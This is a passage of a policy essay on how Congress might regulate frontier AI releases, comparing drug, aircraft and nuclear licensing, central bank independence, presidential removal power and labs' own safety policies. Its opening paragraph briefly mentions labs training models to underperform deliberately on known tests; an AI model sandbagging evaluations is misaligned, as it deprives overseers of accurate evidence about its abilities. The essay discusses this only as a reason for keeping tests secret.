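The administration's best defense starts with the labs' consent. Officials say they prefer working with the industry to regulating it, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The voluntary process is also faster, since the GPT-5.6 episode took about two weeks and an ordinary federal regulation often takes more than a year. Officials also have good reasons for some secrecy, because details of the tests could point attackers to unfixed flaws, and labs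 could train their models to do badly on purpose on a test they had seen. Congress has given the executive branch no proper procedure for handling a dangerous model, so if officials believe they have found one, asking the lab to wait is surely better than sending another export letter of doubtful legality.

Secrecy is a reason to withhold the test but not the rest of the framework, since publishing who decides, how long they may take and how a lab can object would not help hackers. The lack of a statute is a good excuse for improvising once or twice, but it becomes less convincing the longer the improvisation lasts, especially when the president has resisted new AI rules.

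The two sides are closer on substance than they sound. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to court review. It objects that Congress never voted for the current version.

### How to tell whether a lab agreed freely

The most convincing evidence that the system is voluntary would be a lab that refused and suffered nothing for it. The New York Times faced a similar choice in 2004, when the Bush administration asked it not to publish a story about warrantless wiretapping. The paper waited about a year and then published the story over the president's objections. Its earlier agreement to wait looks voluntary partly because it later felt able to publish. No lab has yet launched a leading model against the White House's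 wishes and kept it online without interference. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, has not signed the accord. If it turned down an invitation and is still treated the same as the signatories, that would support the administration's case.

A lab's earlier plans also help show whether a restricted launch was its own idea. It can be, since Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April, before the June order existed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, but adds that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gives this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. But OpenAI already knew all this when it planned an open launch, so the request must have changed its plan.

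OpenAI also wrote that it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". If it had felt free to launch, the strongest path would have been to launch. The remark suggests that OpenAI expected refusing to do it more harm than a two-week delay. It might have feared an export letter, or only bad relations with the people writing the framework. Its emails with the White House would probably show which it feared, and a congressional committee could subpoena OpenAI's side of them.

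Bargaining is weaker evidence. The final order's shorter review window suggests that the industry could push back, but it did so as a group, while the order was still a draft and before Lutnick had sent his letter. A single lab with a finished model and impatient customers is in a much worse position to bargain.

The administration could make consent more believable without Congress by putting each request in writing and promising that no agency will use export controls, procurement or the FTC to punish a refusal. But a president can withdraw such a promise as easily as he made it. Congress would have to pass a statute to give labs a right to refuse that courts would reliably enforce.

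## What did Congress decide itself for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants?

Congress has written licensing statutes for several other dangerous products. A company that wants to sell a medicine, certify an airliner or run a reactor can look up what it has to prove, who will judge the proof and how to object. OpenAI had no such rules to consult when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as models for approving frontier AI, though they think Congress would have to pass a new law first.

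### Medicines

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines until the FDA approves it. The drug's sponsor must show that it is safe and effective, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (1975). The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" for the use on its label, or if the agency has too little information to tell whether it is safe.

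Congress also specified that a company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works, which means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies in patients. Congress left the FDA to decide, for each product, how many patients a trial needs and which side effects are tolerable in, say, a cancer drug. A company can ask the FDA to agree on a trial's design in advance. Once testing has begun, the FDA can depart from the written agreement only if the company consents or a senior official identifies a substantial scientific problem.

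The FDA has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still can't sell the drug. The original 1938 law had the opposite default. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much like the deadline in the imaginary Named Hazards Act. Congress changed this in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Human trials still follow something like the old rule, since a company may start one 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA puts it on hold.

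The FDA can withdraw an approval after offering the company a hearing. If there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the health secretary can suspend the approval immediately, but Congress forbade the secretary to delegate this power. A company can challenge a refusal or withdrawal of approval in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The drug normally stays off the market during the case.

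The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) explains that the agency cannot order a recall of a human drug, although it can ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. Companies usually recall defective drugs voluntarily to avoid court action. During the opioid crisis, Congress gave the FDA the power to order recalls, but only of controlled substances, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a House bill introduced in March, would extend that power to all drugs.

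### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has modeled a proposal for AI on the FAA's system, which starts with an aircraft's design. Under the U.S. Code's section on type certificates, the FAA must approve a design by issuing a type certificate when it finds that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the agency's own minimum standards. The manufacturer must certify that its data show compliance. Factories and individual planes need their own certificates.

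Congress left the engineering standards to the FAA, which can write new ones for a single product. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Type Certificates*, the FAA sets special conditions when existing standards do not adequately cover a novel feature of a design.

Congress also lets the FAA delegate some of its checking to private people, including a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software Boeing had added to the design repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. FAA officials had not fully understood how much the software could do.

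In December 2020, Congress kept the delegation but changed its terms. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, however much work the agency delegates, and the pilots' manual must describe the system. A company that knowingly breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Congress also made an engineering decision itself by requiring new airliners to have a particular kind of crew alerting system, but it left most such decisions to the FAA. The larger change was that legislators no longer trusted the FAA and Boeing to decide between themselves what the FAA needed to know.

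The statute has no deadline after which a design is approved automatically. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a timetable, and if they miss a major milestone, the problem goes to senior managers on both sides. A manufacturer that disagrees with the FAA about whether its design complies can appeal within the agency, but no court may review the result. Courts can review other FAA orders, such as the revocation of a certificate.

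The National Academies explain that after certification, the FAA can issue airworthiness directives to correct unsafe conditions in planes already in service. It can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

### Nuclear plants

Congress gave the nuclear regulator the vaguest standard of the three. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (Title 42 of the U.S. Code) required "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" without defining "adequate". A company originally needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) that the regulator must make a positive finding of safety before a reactor operates. Since 1992 a company has been able to apply for a combined license to do both, but the regulator must still confirm that the plant has passed the required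 tests before it starts.

The vagueness mattered when a Florida utility applied to build two reactors about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, argued that the plant had to withstand a bombing attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to consider this, saying that protecting the country from enemies was the military's job and that no practical reactor design could resist every modern weapon.

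The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) that nothing in the act settled whether "health and safety" covered enemy attack, and held that the commission could exclude it. The judges called the scheme "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency. Congress had given the commission that responsibility deliberately, because President Eisenhower had warned that it would be unwise to anticipate by law all the problems of an industry that did not yet exist. Congress also set up a committee of both houses to watch the commission.

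An AI statute that required models to be "safe" would leave a similar gap. The agency would have to decide whether a lab must protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service or only from ordinary thieves. Its choice could enormously change the cost of running a lab, and a court might well uphold either one.

The NRC's powers after licensing are the strongest of the three. Under other sections of the same title, it can suspend or revoke a license and, in cases of extreme importance, enter a plant and run it before going through the normal procedures, provided it pays compensation. The act also gives a hearing to anyone whose interests a license may affect, which is how Siegel got into the case. The drug law gives its special appeal only to the applicant. In an AI statute, Congress would have to decide whether only a lab may challenge a refusal, or whether others, such as a hospital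 that fears hackers, may also challenge an approval.

### The three systems compared

| | Medicines (FDA) | Aircraft (FAA) | Reactors (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory standard | Tests show the drug is "safe", with "substantial evidence" that it works | "Properly designed and manufactured, performs properly", and meets FAA standards | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety |
| Who must prove it | The company | The manufacturer | The plant's owner |
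| If the agency is late | No approval | No certificate, and managers step in | No license |
| Power after approval | Suspend or withdraw approval, but order recalls only of controlled substances | Order repairs or ground the fleet | Suspend or revoke the license, or take over the plant |
| Review for the company | Hearing, then a federal appeals court | Internal appeal only, for disputes over a design's compliance | Hearing, then a federal appeals court |

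In each statute, Congress required companies to get permission, specified what that requirement is meant to protect, and kept the product off the market during the agency's review. The agency writes the technical standards and judges each product, so members of Congress never vote on a particular drug or reactor. Because Congress created the licensing requirement expressly, nobody has to infer it from a vague phrase, as the FDA tried to do with cigarettes.

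### A new mission for the nuclear regulator

Agencies like these tend to be cautious, since the public notices an accident but may never hear of a useful product that did not get built. President Trump made this complaint about the NRC in his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those the NRC had authorized since then had entered commercial operation. Cheap gas and high construction costs surely contributed too.

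In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits. Congress kept the requirement of adequate protection, as the text in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Updating NRC Mission Statement* (2025) shows. The old statement described the agency's job as licensing and regulating nuclear energy to provide that protection, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. In January 2025, the NRC approved a new statement, which says the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025).

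Trump's order went much further than the act. It required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, and reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm. The NRC has since shortened its hearings through a rule it finished in October 2026, which should resolve most contested cases in about a year without changing the safety standards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Another NRC rule lets applicants rely on earlier safety reviews of the same design by the Energy Department or the military.

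In *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was challenging itself to meet the timelines but would take longer if safety required it. He also rejected a claim by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring it to submit rule changes to the White House.

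Congress voted for a change of direction, but the president and the NRC are deciding how far to go, and the standard is still "adequate protection", as it was when the agency was approving almost nothing. An equally open-ended AI statute could produce a near-ban under one president and a formality under the next. A lab could not plan around that, and legislators who thought they had voted for a certain level of safety would find that they had not. Some people would still call it democratic, since voters choose the president.

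### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Unlike a drug, a frontier model has no single intended use, and this is the most serious difference in what the regulator has to judge. The FDA judges whether a drug is safe for the use on its label, so it can accept side effects in a cancer treatment that it would never accept in a headache pill. The same frontier model might write a wedding speech and find a flaw in a bank's software. The patient who takes a drug also usually gets both the risk and the benefit, whereas a model that is good at hacking may benefit a software company and harm a hospital the company has never dealt with.

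An agency told only to decide whether such a model is "safe" would have to choose which harms count, as it would under the imaginary Unacceptable Risk Act. That weakens the case for leaving release decisions to an agency under a general standard. A reactor also puts its neighbors at risk to supply other people with electricity, and Congress let the NRC judge how much risk was acceptable. But the NRC deals mainly with one kind of harm, the release of radiation. If Congress named the harms that mattered for AI, the agency's job would be much more like the NRC's.

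The shortage of accepted tests is less of an objection to using an agency, because Congress would be even worse at devising them. The FAA's special conditions show that a regulator can set standards for a new kind of product. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) recommends serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI, to be applied to actual models only after a good deal of preparatory work.

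The lack of tests makes the burden of proof much harder to write into a statute. The FDA must refuse a drug when it has too little information. Under the same rule, an AI agency could refuse almost any frontier model, because nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered dangerous abilities. If the agency had to prove danger instead, as in the Named Hazards Act, nearly every model would be allowed because the tests are poor. The choice between these rules could affect the outcome of more cases than the safety standard does, so Congress should make it openly. Congress could soften either rule by letting labs agree on tests with the agency in advance, as drug companies do.

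The speed of AI development also makes the statute harder to write, but it favors delegation because an agency can replace an obsolete test without a vote of both houses. The existing deadlines would be far too slow. If the FDA's 180-day clock had started when OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, it would have run until December 23, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for a field that moves this fast. Congress could exempt the tests from public comment, as it did with most export controls, but labs would then have less protection against a badly chosen test.

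Labs also keep changing their models after release. The FAA can require a supplemental certificate when someone modifies an approved design, which is reasonable for a new engine. But needing similar approval for the new classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 could have delayed a safety improvement. Congress would have to exempt such changes or let the agency decide which ones need approval.

Congress would also have to choose the stage at which a lab needs permission. The drug law covers human trials and sales, while the nuclear law applies before construction. A lab can use a powerful model internally for months before selling access to it, so a statute copied from the drug law would not cover the earlier decisions to train the model and use it internally.

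Recall works better for closed-weight models than for medicines, since people still have pills at home after a company recalls them. It works much worse for published weights, which, unlike pills, don't run out or expire. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX after mistakenly certifying it, but if an agency wrongly approved the publication of a model's weights, neither it nor Congress could do anything comparable.

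This is the strongest reason not to leave a release decision entirely to an agency. Delegation is easier to accept when the legislature can correct the agency later, but it can't undo the release of a model's weights. Congress could hardly vote on every open-weight model, so requiring a vote would in effect ban most of them. It could instead set a separate, stricter standard for publishing weights, including whether doubt should count against the lab, and let the agency apply it to each model.

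## Is central bank independence a good model for an AI regulator?

The NRC's legal standard stayed the same while its practice changed with the president. Congress could try to prevent such swings at an AI regulator by making it independent, as it did with the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Fed raises and lowers short-term interest rates, which affect nearly everyone who has a job, savings or a mortgage. No elected official votes on these rates, and the president may not fire a Fed governor over a disagreement about them.

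The usual justification for central bank independence is that politicians who control interest rates will be tempted to break their own promises. Expertise alone does not justify it, since a president could hire the same economists and still make the final decisions.

### The temptation to inflate

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem of time inconsistency. The best policy to promise may no longer be the best to carry out once people have relied on the promise. Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the consequences for inflation in 1983.

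Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, so they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If prices rise faster than they guessed, employers receive more for what they sell while paying the same wages, so they hire more people. A government approaching an election would like the extra hiring, but only unexpected inflation produces it.

Suppose the government values each percentage point of unexpected inflation at 10 points, because of the extra jobs, and that inflation itself costs the square of its rate. The government's score is then:

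10 × (actual inflation − expected inflation) − (actual inflation)²

| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | −50 |
| Government delivers 5% | +25 | −25 |

The government scores higher with 5 percent inflation in both columns. If the public expects no inflation, breaking the promise earns 25 points. If the public expects 5 percent, zero inflation scores even lower than 5 percent, because employers are stuck with wages they cannot afford and lay people off. The public can work this out, so it expects 5 percent. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs and scores −25, when it could have scored 0.

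In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In this example, a central banker who values a point of surprise inflation at 2 instead of 10 would choose a rate of 1 percent. The public would expect 1 percent, and the country would lose only 1 point. But this works only if the government cannot overrule or fire the banker when an election approaches. The banker is useful because she disagrees with the government of the day, so the arrangement is democratic only if legislators want low inflation in the long run and chose to bind themselves to it.

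The idea that a legislature should give up direct control of the money supply is much older than the mathematical argument for it. The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress realized that it would have to "tie its own hands" and put the power to create money somewhere else.

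The evidence that independence works is decent but not conclusive. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen replied that a country whose banks and investors hate inflation may end up with both low inflation and an independent central bank. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, wrote that while there he never felt the temptation assumed in the standard model, which is to raise employment through surprise inflation. But presidents have felt it, and White House tapes recorded Richard Nixon pressing the Fed's chairman for easier money before the 1972 election.

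### What Congress kept

Congress gave the Fed the goals of "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" but left it to decide what these words mean in practice. In 2012 the Fed announced that it understood stable prices to mean 2 percent annual inflation, a number no legislator had voted on. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England only decides how to reach it.

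Congress also decided who sets interest rates. The president nominates the Fed's seven governors, and the Senate confirms them for staggered 14-year terms. The governors set rates together with some of the presidents of the 12 regional banks. Private commercial banks own these regional banks. The Fed's chair must testify before Congress twice a year. The Fed funds itself, so Congress cannot punish it by cutting its annual budget, but Congress could change any of these rules by passing a law.

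In 2010 Congress narrowed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 the Fed used this power to help another bank buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, and then to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. These loans put public money at risk to rescue particular companies, which looked a lot like government spending. Under the 2010 changes, the Fed may make emergency loans only through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, may not rescue a single failing firm, and needs the Treasury secretary's approval.

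Congress was comfortable with independent officials setting one interest rate for everyone, but much less comfortable with them choosing which companies to save. A body that approved or blocked frontier models would constantly make decisions about particular companies, so its work would be more like the Federal Reserve's loan to AIG than a change in interest rates.

### How far judges defer

American judges have almost no say over interest rates. In 1929, after an investor sued the Federal Reserve Bank of New York over its efforts to tighten credit, a federal appeals court wrote that reviewing such decisions would be an "unthinkable burden" on any banking system.

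Later challengers mostly failed because they lacked standing, which requires a person to show a specific harm that the defendant caused and a court can fix. In *Reuss v. Balles* (1978), a congressman argued that the presidents of the regional banks should not vote on monetary policy because neither the president nor the Senate had appointed them. An appeals court ruled that he lacked standing. In *Committee for Monetary Reform v. Board of Governors* (1985), the same court dismissed a similar claim from businesses and individuals who said high interest rates had hurt them. They could not show that a committee with different members would have chosen lower rates.

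This protection would not carry over well to AI. A lab could easily prove harm if the regulator blocked its model, but someone who feared a cyberattack from an approved model would struggle to do so. Unless Congress gave the public a right to sue, judges would mostly hear complaints that the regulator was too strict.

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to defer to the European Central Bank (ECB). Since 2015 the ECB had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to try to raise inflation, which was too low. German citizens had complained to the court that the ECB had gone beyond monetary policy into economic policy, which the EU's members had largely kept for themselves. The EU's Court of Justice had already approved the purchases, but the German judges, by seven votes to one, called its reasoning incomprehensible and refused to follow it.

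Germany's constitutional court objected that the ECB had not shown how it weighed the side effects of its bond purchases on savers, house prices, pensions and weak companies that survived on cheap credit. It did not rule that the ECB had bought too many bonds. If the ECB failed to show this within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament accepted its explanation, and the purchases continued.

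The judges had a serious reason for this ruling, although many European lawyers thought a national court should not have made it. Voters cannot remove central bankers, so somebody has to check that they stay within the job the legislature gave them. That is fairly easy when the job is to set an interest rate, but it became difficult once the ECB was buying enough bonds to affect the whole economy. An AI regulator would be difficult to check from the start, because blocking a powerful model affects research, jobs and software security as well as the danger the regulator is worried about.

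### Tucker's conditions

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions that a power should meet before legislators in a democracy insulate it from day-to-day politics. Suppose Congress wanted to insulate a body that could block the release of a frontier model or slow the whole industry.

Tucker requires legislators to give an independent agency a goal clear enough that they can check whether the agency is meeting it. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and anyone can compare it with the central bank's 2 percent target. There is no comparable measure for "safe AI". Congress could name particular harms to prevent, such as attacks on hospitals, but disasters are rare, and five years without one might mean that the regulator was good, lucky or far too strict. It is hard even to say what legislators should measure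 if the regulator has the power to set the industry's pace.

Society's preferences should also be fairly stable and concern a major harm to society. A ban on models that help people start epidemics would probably qualify, since almost everyone wants to prevent epidemics. People agree much less about how fast AI should advance, and they may well change their minds as they see how it affects their jobs or medical care.

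An independent agency needs tools that people can confidently expect to work and enough outside experts to criticize how it uses them. Higher interest rates eventually reduce inflation, and many economists outside the Fed criticize its decisions. An AI regulator could certainly keep a closed-weight model off the American market, but it would be much less sure which models to block, because the tests are poor. It also could not stop a foreign lab from publishing weights. Many of the people best able to criticize its decisions would work for the labs it regulates.

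Tucker's most demanding condition is that unelected officials should not make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about a society's values, and should not materially shift political power. Central banks do not fully meet it. Low interest rates help borrowers at the expense of savers, and bond purchases make people who own houses and shares richer. Central bankers usually reply that these are side effects that elected politicians can correct through taxes and spending.

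The argument that taxes can compensate those who lose from a central bank's decisions would be weak if applied to an AI regulator. Delaying one lab's model by six months helps its competitors. Letting certain banks, police forces or armies use a model first gives them an advantage over everyone else. A regulator that controlled the pace of deployment would also influence how soon people lose jobs to AI and how soon patients get new drugs. Taxes could compensate some of the losers, but they could not easily undo a shift in military or political power.

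Congress must also be able to oversee the agency. It has overseen the Fed for more than a century and can consult many outside economists. But it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it would have to rebuild some technical staff before it could usefully question an AI regulator. Tucker adds that officials whom nobody can fire need another motive to do the job well, and he thinks public esteem can provide one. Central bankers get a lot of esteem. An AI regulator's staff might too, but the labs would also offer them jobs.

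A narrow power to keep models off the market if they cross a danger threshold set in law might meet most of these conditions. A general power to set the pace of AI development would fail several of them badly, even if the people using it were wise.

### Is racing a commitment problem?

Tucker also requires a commitment problem like the one with inflation. The case for an insulated AI regulator is strongest on this condition, because politicians may sincerely want to block dangerous models and still give in when they have to decide.

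Suppose Congress forbids the release of any model that helps untrained users break into hospital networks. If a lab believes that officials will enforce the rule, it spends extra months on safeguards, and the government doesn't have to block the release. If the lab expects a waiver, it skips the safeguards, finishes the model and points out that a Chinese competitor is three months behind. The government must then choose between allowing a dangerous model and losing the lead, and it may well grant the waiver. As with inflation, much of the harm comes from the expectation that the government will give in.

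The shortened review period in Trump's June order is weak evidence of this kind of pressure, though officials may have decided that the draft was too demanding.

The comparison has a serious flaw, however. A country benefits from keeping its own inflation low whatever other countries do, but it may gain much less from holding back its own models if a rival releases equally dangerous ones. Politicians who then want to drop the rule might be responding sensibly to new facts rather than giving in to temptation. An independent American regulator could make American promises more believable, but it could not commit China to anything, which a treaty would address more directly.

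Commercial racing between American labs fits the theory better, because one regulator can bind all of them at once. But the regulator doesn't have to be independent. Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" argues for rules that are hard to change. The imaginary Named Hazards Act comes close to that, since it lists the abilities that justify blocking a model. However, the act allows the agency to block a release without requiring it to. To follow the paper's advice fully, Congress would have to make the block mandatory when a model fails the test, and reserve any waiver for itself.

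### Who can fire the regulator?

Congress probably could not make a new agency that regulates the labs independent, however strong the case for doing so. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Congress then set up many other commissions the same way.

In 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while the case continued. But it said the Fed was different because it is a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the Fed's independence rests on "the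 same constitutional and analytic foundations" as the labor board's, as reported in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

The Supreme Court issued its final decision on the other agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to do so, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who use it on his behalf so that voters know whom to blame.

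Roberts defined executive power broadly enough to include everything the trade commission does when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes companies to court. He wrote that an agency carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". An AI regulator that ordered a lab not to release a model would clearly be exercising executive power under this definition.

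On the same day, the Supreme Court made an exception for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Trump had tried to fire her five days after a housing official accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court held five to four that she could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It also held that Congress may protect Fed governors from dismissal without cause. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not control. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin a national bank's credit.

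Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and the line they drew has critics on each side. Justice Thomas objected that the early banks had no governmental power, did not officially set monetary policy and were hardly a model for the Fed, whose designers admired the German Reichsbank. In her dissent in the trade commission case, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Her question is a good one, because Hamilton was worried about temptation, and politicians face it over many things besides money.

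But the weakness of the distinction does not help an AI agency. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb concluded in *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* that the key to the Fed's exception seems to be "historical pedigree", which a new AI agency would lack. Congress could not easily avoid this problem by having the Fed regulate AI, either. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

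Even the Fed's protection has limits. The ruling leaves presidents room to fire governors if they establish legal cause more carefully (Axios, *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*, 2026). In August 2026 the White House told Cook that Trump was again considering dismissing her, and she replied that he had no legal basis to do so (ABC News, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*, 2026). If he removed her, his appointees would gain a majority on the Fed's board.

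### What Congress could still build

Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the trade commission ruling, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Congress will know this when it writes an AI statute. A vague instruction to block "unacceptable" models would in practice let the president decide which models are unacceptable, so Congress has a good reason to write a more precise instruction.

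Congress can still make an agency harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or more than a bare majority to approve it. A president could fire members who disagreed with him, but the Senate could refuse to confirm their replacements, which might leave the agency unable to act.

Whether an agency without enough members to act would restrain the labs depends on what happens when it does nothing. If a lab needs approval before release, as a drug company does, the vacancies would keep every new model off the market. If a lab may release a model unless the agency objects, the vacancies would let every model through, and a president who wanted that result could get it by firing members.

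The more promising option is to separate testing from the power to block. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and he distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. Congress could therefore try to set up an independent body to test frontier models and publish the results, except for details that would help attackers. An agency under the president would then decide how to respond. Courts might object if the independent body could punish a lab for refusing to hand over a model, so the agency under the president would probably have to enforce the duty to provide models for testing.

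Such a body would help the public judge decisions about AI, roughly as inflation statistics help it judge decisions about interest rates. It could not stop a president from waiving the rules for a favored lab, but the public would already know that the lab's model had failed.

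## What may be left to the labs and to private auditors?

Federal law sets no danger threshold that a president could waive, so the only thresholds are the ones the labs set for themselves. Congress could leave it that way or hand some of the checking to private bodies, as it has with stockbrokers and horse racing.

### How a lab decides

Most lab safety policies work in a similar way. The lab lists model abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the policy requires certain safeguards before release, such as filters on users' requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

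The tests are not always conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. Doubt counted against Anthropic, as it does against a drug company under drug law, but only because Anthropic had chosen that rule for itself.

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. At OpenAI, a staff group advises on safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the people with the final say are also responsible for funding the next model.

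The labs can change these policies too. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one lab stopped while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

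That may well be true, and it is a fair reason not to pause alone. But the promise was meant for a time when models became dangerous and stopping was expensive, and competition makes stopping expensive. Central banks have the same trouble keeping promises of low inflation, except that here the board that made the promise could also withdraw it. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its 2025 policy, which lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

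California now constrains large labs slightly by requiring them to publish their safety policies and follow them. A lab that makes a significant change must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Labs still set the thresholds in those policies themselves.

### Who got Mythos

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on a decision left to the lab alone. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would use the model for defensive security work with selected organizations. Before giving anyone outside the company access, it had briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave some of them access to the model.

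The organizations on the list could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. A regional hospital that was not on the list would receive the fixes for any partner's software it ran, but nobody was using Mythos to check the systems it had built itself. A bank on the list also had an advantage over a bank that wasn't. Anthropic had no duty to publish its selection criteria, and an organization it left out had nowhere to appeal.

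Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to chosen partners was probably still a good one. An open release would have given the model to criminals along with everyone else, and no agency had a procedure for choosing the partners. Anthropic could also correct its choices, as it did when it added another 150 organizations. But it could just as lawfully have released Mythos to everybody on the first day. People who are comfortable with lab discretion because of how Anthropic used it in April may be less comfortable with a more reckless company holding the same model.

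### Two uses Anthropic refused

While Anthropic was deciding who could use Mythos, it was also in court with one of its largest customers, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The contract terms allowed many uses, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance on those terms after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

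These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin also described how the relationship broke down. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

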